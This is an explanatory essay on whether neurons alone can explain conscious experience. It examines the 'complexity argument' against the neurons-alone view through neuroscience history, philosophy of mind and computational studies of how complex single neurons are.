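# Can Neurons Alone Explain the Mind? The Argument That Consciousness Is More Complex Than Any Single Neuron

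## Neurons, conscious experience and what "explained by neurons alone" means

Neurons are the cells that carry and process signals in the brain and nerves. Many neuroscientists and philosophers hold that the joint activity of neurons, with nothing added, accounts for conscious experience, which is what it is like for someone to see, feel or think. A common reason for doubting this neurons-alone view is that a neuron looks simple while conscious experience looks enormously rich. In the complexity argument, this doubt becomes the claim that neurons cannot explain consciousness because consciousness is more complex than any single neuron.

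People who argue about whether neurons alone can explain the mind often misunderstand each other. Some mean a single neuron and others mean billions, and "explain" can refer to several claims of very different strength.

### What a neuron does

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches that receive signals (the dendrites) and one long fibre that sends signals out (the axon). The junction between an axon and another cell is a synapse.

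When a spike, a brief electrical pulse, reaches the end of an axon, it triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap of about 20 nanometres between that cell and the next. The chemical binds to receptor molecules on the receiving cell, usually on a dendrite, and the receptors let charged particles through the cell's membrane. This slightly shifts the voltage across the membrane for a few thousandths of a second. The shift makes the receiving cell more likely to fire a spike of its own at an excitatory synapse, and less likely at an inhibitory one.

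A single synapse rarely determines whether a neuron fires. Voltage shifts from many synapses spread along the dendrites towards the cell body, fading on the way, and they add up if they arrive close enough together. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. If the combined input raises the voltage near the base of the axon past a threshold, often around 55 millivolts below the outside, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in and the cell fires a spike. Stronger input does not make the spike bigger, though it can make the cell fire sooner or more often. The membrane renews the spike along the axon, so it reaches the far ends at full strength and acts on the next set of synapses there.

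The number of neurons in a human brain is less certain than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a count of four brains from men aged 50 to 71. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 73 to 99 billion. A second team applied the same method to five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of about 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found that sex, age and brain weight did not clearly explain the difference. The counts support only a range of 60 to 100 billion.

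Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons lie in the cerebral cortex, its folded outer sheet, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues, 2003) puts the number of synapses in the neocortex, which makes up most of that sheet, at roughly 150 trillion. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) gives an average of 164 trillion for five young men. People often quote these numbers for the whole brain, but they cover only the neocortex. The figures in *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, work out to an average of 7,000 synapses per neocortical neuron. A direct reconstruction of a piece of human cortex half the size of a grain of rice gives a similar figure. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of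 human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in that piece, or some 9,000 synapses per neuron.

### How the cell became the unit of explanation

Nineteenth-century microscopists could not tell whether the brain consisted of separate cells. In 1873 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi found a silver stain that turned whole nerve cells black, including their branches, against a pale background. Golgi thought the branches joined into one continuous network. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and reported in 1888 that nerve cells in the brains of birds do not join. The two shared the Nobel Prize in 1906, and each argued against the other's view in his Nobel lecture.

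Ramón y Cajal (1906), in *The structure and connexions of neurons*, described nerve cells as separate units that touch without merging. He held that signals run towards the cell body in the dendrites and away from it in the axon. Golgi (1906), in *The neuron doctrine*, split the doctrine into three claims and disputed each: that a neuron grows from a single embryonic cell, that it remains a single cell in the adult, and that it is an independent unit of function. Against the third claim, he pointed out that one nerve fibre may connect with a huge number of cells in distant parts of the nervous system. He concluded that nerve cells, "instead of working individually, act together".

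In the 1950s, electron microscopes showed a gap at the synapse, which settled the anatomy in Cajal's favour. But some neurons connect directly through small channels, and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Brain Cells Form 'Pneumatic Tubes' to Spread Toxic Molecules* (2025) describes thin tubes that carry calcium and other material from one neuron's dendrites to another cell. These exceptions mean that neurons are not always fully separate, but they don't support Golgi's view that neurons form a single network.

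Golgi's remark about function is a separate matter, because cells can be structurally separate and still work together. Cajal never denied this, and he thought that certain axon branches in the cerebellum bind neighbouring neurons of the same kind into a "dynamic ensemble". Later usage, though, tied the anatomy to a claim about explanation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the neuron doctrine as the idea that neurons are the basic units of the nervous system and that understanding their activity is enough to understand the brain. Cajal's microscope slides supported the first part, but the discovery that the units are cells does not by itself establish the second, which is a prediction about how explanation will go.

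### One neuron or many

"Neurons cannot explain consciousness" can mean that no single neuron can do it, or that no number of neurons can do it together. Almost everyone accepts the first claim, but the second is disputed and does not follow from the first without a further premise about how wholes relate to their parts.

Even the scientists who have put most weight on single cells have not claimed that one cell could explain the mind. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow argued that perception should be explained at the level of single neurons, not groups. Yet the passage from Barlow that Gold and Stoljar (1999) quote in *A neuron doctrine in the philosophy of neuroscience* refers to "the interactions of individual cells". Researchers can now record many neurons at once, and Yuste (2015), in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, argues that these recordings show groups of neurons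 acting as working units, with properties that emerge from the group. Here, such a group is called a population, meaning neurons whose joint activity carries information or does work that no member does alone.

A crude model shows how much the two readings differ. *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, a review of mathematical models of the cortex, treats each neuron as either quiet or active, though it acknowledges that real neurons are more complicated. One such neuron has two possible states, while the 50 billion that the review counts in the cortex have about 10 to the power of 15 billion. With the much lower count of 16 billion given earlier, the exponent is still nearly 5 billion. Most of these states presumably never occur in a living brain, and a large number of possible states is no evidence of experience. But it does mean that how limited one neuron is tells us little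 about what the cortex can do.

According to the single-neuron theory, each conscious experience belongs to an individual neuron, and many neurons have similar experiences at once. Few people hold this theory, and the view that neurons alone can explain the mind does not depend on it.

### What conscious experience is, and what it is not

Conscious experience includes the look of a ripe tomato, the pain of a stubbed toe and the sound of a sentence rehearsed silently. Philosophers call the felt qualities of these experiences qualia.

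These seem to differ from the things a person can do with the same information. A driver at a traffic light can distinguish red from green, remember a minute later which light was on, and tell a passenger. Discrimination, memory and report are functions, meaning jobs that some mechanism has to perform. A light sensor wired to a recorder and a loudspeaker could do all three, but few people would think red looks like anything to it.

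In people, the functions and the experience usually occur together, but one can occur, or seem to occur, without the other. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to a light well above chance while insisting that they see nothing, a condition called blindsight. Other patients may have experiences they cannot report. Doctors judged one patient to be in a vegetative state after a severe head injury, and the patient gave no sign of awareness. But when researchers asked the patient to imagine playing tennis, a scanner showed the same pattern of brain activity as in healthy people. Neither case is conclusive. A blindsight patient may have some faint experience but apply too strict a standard for calling it seeing, and normal brain activity in an unresponsive patient is strong evidence of experience but not proof.

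In an influential 1990 article, the biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that scientists can study consciousness without first defining it, as the National Library of Medicine's *From Molecular Biology to Neurobiology, 1976-2004* recounts. That is sensible advice for research, but it works less well in an argument about whether consciousness is too complex for neurons to explain, since the answer may depend on whether "consciousness" means the experience or the functions. If it means the functions, a good neural account of how people sort colours would count heavily towards explaining it. Whether that account would also explain the look of red is the problem of the explanatory gap.

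### Crick's hypothesis

The best-known modern statement of the neurons-alone view is Crick's *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (Simon & Schuster, 1994), a book for general readers. Crick, who shared in the discovery of the structure of DNA before turning to the brain, proposed that a person's joys, memories, ambitions and sense of self are "no more than" the combined behavior of a huge number of nerve cells and their associated molecules.

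Crick gave three reasons people find this hard to believe: the nature of consciousness, the feeling of free will, and a reluctance to accept reduction. To reduce a thing is to explain it wholly by its parts and their relations, or to show that it is nothing over and above them. Crick meant explaining each level by the one below, so that the interactions of neurons explain the brain, and ions and molecules explain each neuron. He thought this could stop at chemical atoms, since the inner structure of the nucleus makes almost no difference to chemistry. He expected the ideas at both levels to change as knowledge grew, as happened when biologists who had thought of the gene as an abstract unit of heredity learned that it was a stretch of a molecule.

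The same introduction describes an individual neuron as "in fact rather dumb" and attributes the work to the intricate interaction of many neurons. So Crick, the most prominent defender of the neurons-alone view, would have granted much of what the complexity argument claims about single neurons.

### Four things "neurons explain the mind" can mean

In its weakest sense, "explained by neurons alone" means that neural activity correlates with experience. A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of neural events that is enough for a given conscious experience. "Smallest" excludes the groups of brainstem cells that keep the whole brain awake, because although there would be no experience without them, they do not determine whether a person sees red or blue. "Enough" means only that whenever these events happen, the experience happens too. Crick hoped to go a little further and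 say that a person perceives red if and only if certain neurons behave in a certain way. The "only if" may be too strong, since a brain might produce the same experience in more than one way. Even a perfect correlation would not explain why it holds, and someone who believes in an immaterial soul could accept it, provided that soul and brain always change together.

A stronger claim is that neural activity is enough to produce experience, with no other ingredient, such as a soul, required. Injuries provide only partial evidence for this. Damage to a cubic centimetre or less on each side of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, can abolish awareness, which shows that awareness depends on those cells but not that neurons are enough. To show that, an experimenter would have to bring about an experience by activating neurons, and even then the rest of the brain and body would be running in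 the background. The claim also leaves open whether experience is the neural activity itself or something distinct that the activity produces.

The identity claim, that experience is neural activity in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge, rules out that possibility. Crick's "no more than" expresses this claim, as does the view Gold and Stoljar call materialism, that mental events are nothing more than events in the brain.

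The final claim is that neuroscience will replace psychology, a prediction Gold and Stoljar find in the work of the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, among others. If it is right, theories such as linguists' accounts of grammar are placeholders until a theory in terms of neurons replaces them. Gold and Stoljar argue that this prediction does not follow from materialism. The argument from materialism is that if the mind is the brain, and neuroscience is the science of the brain, then neuroscience is the science of the mind. They reply that "neuroscience" can mean two things here. If it includes psychology, the conclusion is true but trivial. If it covers only the anatomy, physiology and chemistry of neurons, the conclusion does not follow, because a useful explanation of a thing need not mention the parts it is made of. An earthquake, for example, consists of the movements of countless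 particles, but no sensible account of it goes through them one by one.

The earthquake example is a good answer to the prediction about psychology, but it doesn't support the view that experience needs an extra ingredient, because nobody concludes from it that earthquakes involve anything besides rock. Sutton (1999), replying to Gold and Stoljar, denies that a reductionist has to give up the concepts of psychology or carry every reduction down to physics, and defends a position between their two versions. Crick's remark that concepts at both levels change fits Sutton's position, although Gold and Stoljar count Crick among the proponents of the radical version.

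The neurons-alone view is that neurons account for experience, which requires more than a correlation between the two. Its defenders usually accept the identity claim as well. They do not need the prediction about psychology, so an objection to that prediction does not refute the view.

Taken literally, "neurons alone" is narrower than Crick's hypothesis. His more careful restatement of it refers to "nerve cells (and other cells) and the molecules associated with them". The other cells include glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, which are about as numerous as neurons. Crick meant to exclude a soul, not any cell or molecule that turned out to matter. If glia proved essential to experience, Crick's hypothesis could still be true even though the literal neurons-alone view would be false.

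## The complexity argument, premise by premise

Written out in steps, the complexity argument is short:

1. Conscious experience is more complex than any single neuron.
2. Things cannot explain anything more complex than themselves.
3. So neurons cannot explain conscious experience.

This line of thought is common, but philosophers seem not to defend it in this form. Thomson's *List of arguments against physicalism about consciousness* collects ten arguments against the view that consciousness is wholly physical, and none compares the complexity of an experience with that of a cell. The closest is the complaint, which Thomson credits to the biologist T. H. Huxley, that nobody can imagine how mere nervous tissue could produce experience. Huxley compared it to a genie appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp. That complaint would be just as strong however complex nervous tissue was.

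The physician and philosopher Raymond Tallis comes closer. In *Against Neural Philosophy Of Mind* (2020), Tallis argues that neural activity cannot be "something as basic as an experience of red", so it can hardly be identical with "something as complex as a philosophical thought". On this view, complexity only makes an existing problem worse. Most of the essay is about features that Tallis believes no nerve impulse could have, such as being true or false.

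### From one neuron to all of them

Step 1 is about one neuron and step 3 is about all neurons together. Only step 2 can connect these claims, and the word "things" in it has two possible meanings.

It may mean things taken one at a time, so that if each part is less complex than the whole, the parts cannot explain the whole, however many there are and however they are connected. On this reading the conclusion follows from the premises, but this requires a very strong premise. A mechanical clock is more complex than any of its cogs, yet the cogs and their arrangement explain how it keeps time.

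The word may instead mean things taken together, so that the parts and their connections must jointly be at least as complex as whatever they explain. Many people would accept that. But then step 1 is the wrong premise, because it compares an experience with one neuron, and the argument has to show that an experience is more complex than a whole brain. Another problem is finding a measure of complexity that applies to both a cell and an experience.

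### The fallacy of composition

The step from "each neuron is too simple" to "all the neurons together are too simple" is an inference from parts to whole. Such inferences are sometimes sound. For example, if ten crates weigh 20 kilograms each, the stack weighs 200 kilograms, because weights add up. The fallacy of composition is wrongly assuming that a property of the parts carries over to the whole.

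Van Cleave's logic textbook gives a fallacious argument that also uses weight: each member of a gymnastics team weighs less than 110 pounds, so the whole team weighs less than 110 pounds. He adds that arguments from parts to whole are not always fallacies. A lower limit on weight carries over, since if every gymnast weighs more than 80 pounds then so does the team, but an upper limit does not. Step 1 of the complexity argument sets an upper limit on each neuron, which is the kind of claim that fails to carry over even for a property as simple as weight.

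Complexity does not simply add up across parts, because it also depends on how they are arranged. A thousand identical bricks in a heap are hardly more complex than one brick, while a thousand transistors wired into a working radio are far more complex than one transistor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a similar example in which every member of an investigative team may be an excellent researcher, but the team may still be poor because its members cannot work together, a problem that describing each researcher separately would not reveal.

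The reverse mistake, reasoning from whole to parts, is the fallacy of division. Southern Evangelical Seminary's *Fallacy of Division and Composition* gives the example of someone who argues that a complicated machine must have complicated parts. A person who accepts step 2 in its one-at-a-time meaning reasons in much the same way, assuming that whatever explains a complex experience must include some part that is just as complex.

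According to *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014), the logician Howard Kahane complained in 1973 that real-life cases of these fallacies are so unusual that textbook examples tend to be contrived. The complexity argument seems to be a real-life case. However, someone who openly asserts the one-at-a-time version as a premise commits no fallacy and only needs to give a reason for believing it. Even if the argument is bad, its conclusion could be true, because neurons might fail to explain experience for some other reason.

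### Why the second premise feels right

Psychologists have found one possible reason the premise appeals to people. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) proposed in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* that people expect a satisfying explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In their first study, 286 people read short accounts of events, such as a university having a great year, with either one detail or three. On a scale from 1 to 9, those who read three details expected a satisfying explanation to have an average complexity of 5.59, compared with 4.95 for those who read one, a small but reliable difference. According to *Explainable agency* (2024), Lim and Oppenheimer also found that more complex explanations satisfied people more even when the event was simple, though the effect was larger for complex events.

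An expectation like this could make "it's just neurons" sound inadequate, but it applies to the explanation as a whole, and an account of billions of neurons and their connections would be very complex even if each neuron were simple. People's satisfaction with an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it is true. In an earlier experiment that Lim and Oppenheimer describe, people diagnosing an imaginary alien preferred to explain its symptoms with one disease rather than two, and changed their minds only when the two-disease explanation was at least ten times more probable.

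### Descartes's causal principle

The second premise also has a philosophical ancestor in the Third Meditation (1641), where René Descartes held that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. He reasoned, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Theory of Ideas*, that an effect has to get its reality from its cause, and a cause cannot give what it does not have. Any extra reality in the effect would therefore have come from nothing.

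Descartes extended the principle to ideas, arguing that the cause of an idea's content must have at least as much reality as the idea represents its object as having. He had the idea of an infinite being and concluded that, because he was finite, he could not be its source, so God must exist. Sinkler (2020) notes in *Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite* that philosophers usually consider the premise about ideas doubtful.

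Replacing "reality" with "complexity" turns the principle into something close to step 2, but Descartes meant something quite different by "reality". When Thomas Hobbes asked him whether one thing could be more of a thing than another, Descartes answered, in *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, that a substance is more of a thing than a mode, and that an infinite, self-sufficient substance is more of a thing than a finite, dependent one. Bodies and minds are finite substances. A mode is a way that a substance is, such as the shape of a body or an idea in a mind. The ranking follows dependence, because a shape cannot exist without a body, and Descartes thought that no body or mind could exist without God.

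This ranking has nothing to do with complexity. A pebble and a brain are both bodies, so they have the same degree of reality, however much more intricate the brain is. God, whom Descartes considered perfectly simple, ranks highest. A sensation of red is a mode, the lowest rank, so it has less reality than any body. As far as degrees of reality are concerned, then, the principle allows a body to cause an experience.

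Descartes added a stronger requirement, that a cause must contain everything in its effect, either in the same form or in a higher one. Someone could object on that basis that neurons contain nothing like the look of red. But this would be an objection about the kind of thing experience is, not about how complex it is.

Descartes came closest to discussing complexity in *Objections I and II, and Replies*, where he compared the idea of God to the idea of a very ingenious machine. He wrote that the intricacy in such an idea must come from a cause that really contains it. But his principle is about the total cause, and if neurons alone explain the mind, the total cause of an experience is the activity of many neurons together. Even if the principle were about complexity, it would not justify comparing an experience with a single neuron.

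In the same exchange, Descartes's critics, chiefly the friar Marin Mersenne, raised an early counterexample when they pointed out that sun, rain and earth have no life and yet produce flies and plants. Descartes replied that animals, lacking reason, have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. He added that if animals did have such a perfection, sun, rain and earth could not be their whole cause. Flies actually hatch from eggs, but the second part of the reply is still a problem because it lets Descartes dismiss any counterexample by supposing a further cause that nobody has found.

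The critics also suggested that parts of the brain might work together to produce thoughts, which is close to the neurons-alone view, two centuries before anyone identified neurons as separate cells. Descartes replied that he saw no positive grounds for the idea, not that the parts were too simple. He thought people believed it because they had never been without a body and had often found that it hindered their thinking. He compared them to someone shackled since infancy who supposes that he needs the shackles to walk. His own case for separating mind from body was that he could clearly conceive of each without the other.

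### Stronger claims behind the argument

Someone who finds the complexity argument persuasive may have in mind a better, more modest claim than the one in the three steps, namely that no single cell can be the seat of an experience. If the state of one neuron determined everything a person was experiencing, that neuron would need a different state for every experience the person could have, and it may not have enough. If this is right, it refutes the single-neuron theory but not the neurons-alone view, since a population of neurons can take on vastly more states than any of its members. Crick, who thought the individual neuron rather dumb, could have accepted this claim.

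In the early eighteenth century, Samuel Clarke made the much bolder claim, against Anthony Collins, that a whole can never exceed its parts. If this held for complexity and experience, the neurons-alone view would be false, but so would many ordinary explanations. The philosopher John Searle gives the example of water, which is slippery and shiny although no single molecule of it is. Tallis objects that the slipperiness appears only when someone shifts attention from the small scale to the large, which presupposes consciousness. The objection has some force against shininess, which is partly a matter of how things look, but water can make people slip even when they aren't paying attention to it.

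The claim also would not favour a soul over neurons. Many defenders of the soul, including Descartes, have held that it has no parts, which would seem to make it simpler than any cell. They can reply that a soul without parts may still have complex states, but a brain has complex states too.

Tallis himself thinks experience differs from neural activity in kind, so no amount of neural activity could add up to it. If that were true, and if such a difference ruled out explanation, it would defeat the neurons-alone view. But complexity would then be irrelevant to the argument. Hearing a faint hum would be as hard to explain as hearing a symphony, and making neurons a million times more intricate would not help. The question of the explanatory gap is whether such a difference exists.

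The last candidate is a limit on what minds can understand. In *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book about the mind, the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote, "An apparatus of classification cannot explain anything more complex than itself". *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020) quotes this sentence along with his claim that the idea of the mind explaining itself is a contradiction. Roughly, the idea is that a system that sorts things must be able to register more differences than the things themselves have, and no system can do that for itself.

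Hayek's sentence matches the second premise almost word for word, but he means something different by "explain". In the complexity argument, neurons "explain" experience by producing it or being it, whereas Hayek is writing about a mind trying to understand something. His conclusion is therefore about knowledge: people can never fully explain the mind. For phenomena this complex, according to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), they can reach only what Hayek called an "explanation of the principle", a general account of how such a system works, without all the detail.

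Neurons could produce every experience a person has even if nobody could understand how. Hayek himself held both that neurons produce experience and that people cannot fully explain how. In his account, as Lewis (2016) describes it, the pattern of impulses passing through a person's neurons forms a model of the outside world, which the person uses to anticipate events. His limit on explanation also applies only to minds at least as complex as the one doing the explaining. If mice have experiences, Hayek's reasoning gives no grounds for thinking that people could not explain them completely, or that the explanation would need anything besides neurons.

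## How complex a single neuron is

The complexity argument begins by comparing a conscious experience with one neuron. Whether this comparison seems convincing depends on how people picture a neuron, and many imagine a simple switch. That picture comes from a mathematical model more than 80 years old, which leaves out most of what happens in the dendrites.

### The threshold unit

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logical switches. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a pattern-recognition system of the late 1950s, used similar units with adjustable connections.

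Such a threshold unit has inputs x₁ to xₙ, each of which is 1 when on and 0 when off. Each input also has a weight w, which is positive for an excitatory synapse and negative for an inhibitory one. The unit adds up the weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold θ. Its output y is:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise

A unit with two inputs of weight 1 fires only when both are on if its threshold is 2, or when at least one is on if its threshold is 1. But no choice of weights and threshold lets a single unit compute exclusive or (XOR), which would require it to fire only when exactly one of the two inputs is on.

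The formula adds up inputs and produces an all-or-nothing spike, but it leaves out time. The integrate-and-fire model, which dates from 1907, includes time in a simple way. Each incoming spike shifts the voltage by a fixed amount, and the shift then fades, for instance to 37 per cent of its size after 20 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches the threshold, the cell fires and the voltage resets. In both models, an input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs.

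Such simplified units still work well in models of populations, as Whitehouse, Zenginoğlu and colleagues note in *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026). However, they can still be poor descriptions of individual cells.

### What happens in the dendrites

The threshold unit treats all synapses as if they were at a single point. In a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex, they are spread over a large tree of dendrites. A long trunk, the apical dendrite, rises from the cell body and branches near the top, while shorter basal dendrites spread sideways from the base. *Local processors*, a review of dendrite research, reports that the two regions receive different inputs and combine them differently. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of a human neuron from layers 2 and 3, in the upper part of the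 six-layered cortex, have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres, compared with 5.5 in rodents.

Over such distances, a signal that spread passively would often fade before reaching the cell body. But dendrites also contain channels that boost signals locally, including NMDA receptors. These respond to glutamate, the cortex's main excitatory neurotransmitter, but at rest magnesium ions block their channels. The block lifts only when the local voltage rises, usually because neighbouring synapses are active too. If enough of these synapses are active at about the same time, the channels open together and produce a large local voltage change called an NMDA spike, which can last for tens of milliseconds.

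The effect of one input depends on which other inputs are active, how close they are and when they arrive, so no fixed list of weights can describe it. One early approach treated each dendritic branch as a small unit and the cell body as another unit that combines their outputs. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that an artificial network needed at least two layers of units to predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. The timing of each spike is harder to predict.

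### Training a network to imitate a neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, to predict a neuron's spikes from its inputs with millisecond precision. They used the size of the network needed as a measure of how complex the neuron's input-output function was.

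They began with the integrate-and-fire model, feeding it random spikes through 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, meaning one unit between input and output, learned to predict the model's spikes almost perfectly. It scored 0.997, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike as more likely to contain one than a random millisecond without a spike.

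Their main test was a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The simulation used the cell's reconstructed 3D shape and calculated the voltage in each small piece of it, accounting for the ion channels there. The team stimulated excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over the dendritic tree with random spike trains. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), a later account of the same modelling, reports that the training data covered more than 200 hours of simulated activity.

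Ordinary fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, failed to fit the cell at any size the team tried. A temporally convolutional network, which applies the same filters at each moment of the input's recent history, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels. It scored 0.991 on spikes and explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the required depth at five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by the authors' own institute, ELSC, equates this to about 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" for one cortical cell.

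The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated synapses, leaving only a faster type of excitatory receptor whose channels do not depend on voltage. A fully connected network with one hidden layer of 128 units now did as well as the deep network had before, with a score of 0.991. The dendrites kept their shape and their calcium channels, so most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. Some of it came from elsewhere, because a single hidden unit still could not imitate the reduced cell. Without NMDA receptors, the synapses at the far end of the apical dendrite had almost no influence on the cell's output.

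There are reasons to be cautious about saying that a neuron "is" a deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues say that the size of their network is only an upper limit, since a smaller network that they did not find might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) supports this. It describes a single artificial unit that carries a memory from one moment to the next, and a version that groups inputs by branch predicts the same simulated cell accurately with only 8,104 adjustable parameters. The convolutional network may therefore have needed some of its depth because it has no such memory.

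Even when imitating a neuron takes a deep network, the neuron cannot learn everything that network could. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, learning in the neuron would correspond to changing only the network's first layer of weights, while the deeper layers stay fixed because they represent the physics of the cell. The tests also used random inputs. The difficulty of predicting a cell's response to them indicates what the cell could do, but ELSC leaves open which of these abilities the brain uses.

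### Human dendrites and XOR

In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded from living human cells, whereas the network studies imitated a simulation. They used slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours, and placed one electrode in a neuron's cell body and another in its apical dendrite.

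Current injected far out along the dendrite produced spikes that started there, separately from those at the cell body. A drug that blocks sodium channels did not stop these dendritic spikes, but a calcium-channel blocker did. More surprisingly, the dendritic calcium spikes were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it grew, whereas spikes at the cell body keep much the same height. Across 12 dendrites, a current about 40 per cent above threshold reduced the height of the calcium spikes to little more than a third on average. In one cell, injecting 260 or 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not.

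XOR requires a response that peaks at a moderate input. Gidon and colleagues built a computer model of a human cell with this property and placed two groups of 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of its apical dendrite. Either group alone triggered a full dendritic spike, but activating both pushed the input past the level that produces the peak response, and the spike shrank. If a large spike counts as "on", that stretch of dendrite computes XOR, which a single threshold unit cannot do.

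The recordings established the shape of the response, but the XOR result comes from the model. A calcium spike in the dendrite also doesn't always affect what the neuron sends to other cells. The dendritic spikes triggered spikes at the cell body in 17 of the 37 cells tested and stayed in the dendrite in the other 20.

Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested whether a whole neuron could give an XOR response under more lifelike input. They simulated three human cells using Gidon and colleagues' formula for the calcium spike and stimulated the synapses at irregular times. Either group of synapses alone made the cell body fire. When both groups were active, they held the voltage so high that spiking stopped, a state called depolarisation block. This pattern appeared in at least 18 of every 20 runs with different random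 inputs, but never when all the synapses fired at the same instant. Li and colleagues say that only experiments on living neurons can determine whether the full response occurs under natural input.

### Comparing human and rat neurons

If one rat neuron is hard to imitate, a human neuron may be harder still. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, reversed the earlier method to make cells easier to compare. Instead of searching for a network large enough to fit each cell, they trained a network of the same fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, on every cell and measured how well it did. If A is the prediction score described above, their Functional Complexity Index is:

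FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − A)) ÷ 2

The index is 0 when the network scores 0.999 and 1 when it scores only 0.9. The team applied it to simulations of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells from layers 2 to 6, adjusting the inputs so each cell fired about once a second.

The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The lowest score for any human cell was 0.31 and the highest for any rat cell was 0.25, according to Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the team's data page. Converted back to prediction scores, the averages are about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. The network predicted both kinds well, but it fell about twice as far short of a perfect score with the human cells. Rat cells scored higher in layer 5 than in layers 2 and 3, whereas human cells scored highest in layers 2 and 3, which are especially thick in the human cortex.

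Dendrite size and synaptic properties accounted for most of the difference. The total surface area of a cell's dendrites explained 74 per cent of the variation in the index, compared with 29 per cent for a count of intermediate branches. Human NMDA receptors in the models responded more steeply to voltage, and human synapses let through more current. Neither synaptic property alone raised the index much, but together they raised it considerably. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

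The result seems fairly robust. Aizenbud and colleagues obtained nearly the same ranking of cells with networks of two or seven layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review from the same group, compares one human and one rat cell and reports a worse fit for the human cell at every depth tested. But the scores depend on the network chosen, so a score of 0.38 can be interpreted only relative to the test that produced it.

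The models also left out voltage-dependent sodium and calcium channels in the dendrites, because few models of such channels have been checked against experiments. The cells whose complexity the index measured therefore lacked the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded in human dendrites. The human synapse values are also uncertain, since experiments have given conflicting results on whether human NMDA receptors respond more steeply. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, reports the finding as evidence that human cognitive abilities may stem partly from individual cells. That is possible, but the study compared simulated cells and did not test any cognitive ability.

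*Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons*, published in 2026, reports many narrow points along the dendrites of human cortical neurons and proposes that they divide each branch into compartments that can produce strong local responses. If so, neuron models that leave out these narrow points may underestimate how much the parts of a human dendrite do independently.

### Three kinds of complexity

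The word "complex" covers at least three properties of a neuron, and a cell can have a lot of one and little of another.

The simplest measure of a neuron's complexity is its number of inputs. A large human pyramidal cell may have about 30,000 excitatory synapses, far more than the average neocortical neuron. The granule cells of the cerebellum, the most numerous neurons in the brain, typically have only about four excitatory inputs each. More inputs allow more possible input patterns, but a cell that just adds up its inputs is easy to describe no matter how many it has.

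The network studies measure how hard a neuron's input-output function is to imitate, which does not depend only on the number of inputs. Beniaguev and colleagues found that a network with one hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, but imitating a simulated dendritic branch with nine synapses and NMDA receptors took four hidden units. The branch was harder to imitate because the order of its inputs mattered. The same nine synapses produced a different voltage at the cell body when they fired from the tip inwards than when they fired from the inside out. The threshold formula gives the same answer for both orders.

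Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of a neuron's complexity. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* proposes counting how many NMDA spikes a cell can produce at once without their interfering with one another. The count was about 25 for human cells in layers 2 and 3 and about 14 for the rat cells modelled. A cell's complexity can also be hard to separate from its number of inputs. Aizenbud and colleagues placed synapses at a fixed density along the dendrites, so larger cells had more inputs as well as more intricate dendritic trees. Some of the human cells' higher scores on their index may come from the number of inputs alone.

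All these measures assume that synaptic strengths are fixed, but in a living cell they change with experience. Petrovici (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, argues that because the compartments of a dendrite can carry several signals at once, each synapse could compare those signals and correct its own strength locally. The neuron's input-output function at any one moment would then not capture everything the neuron does.

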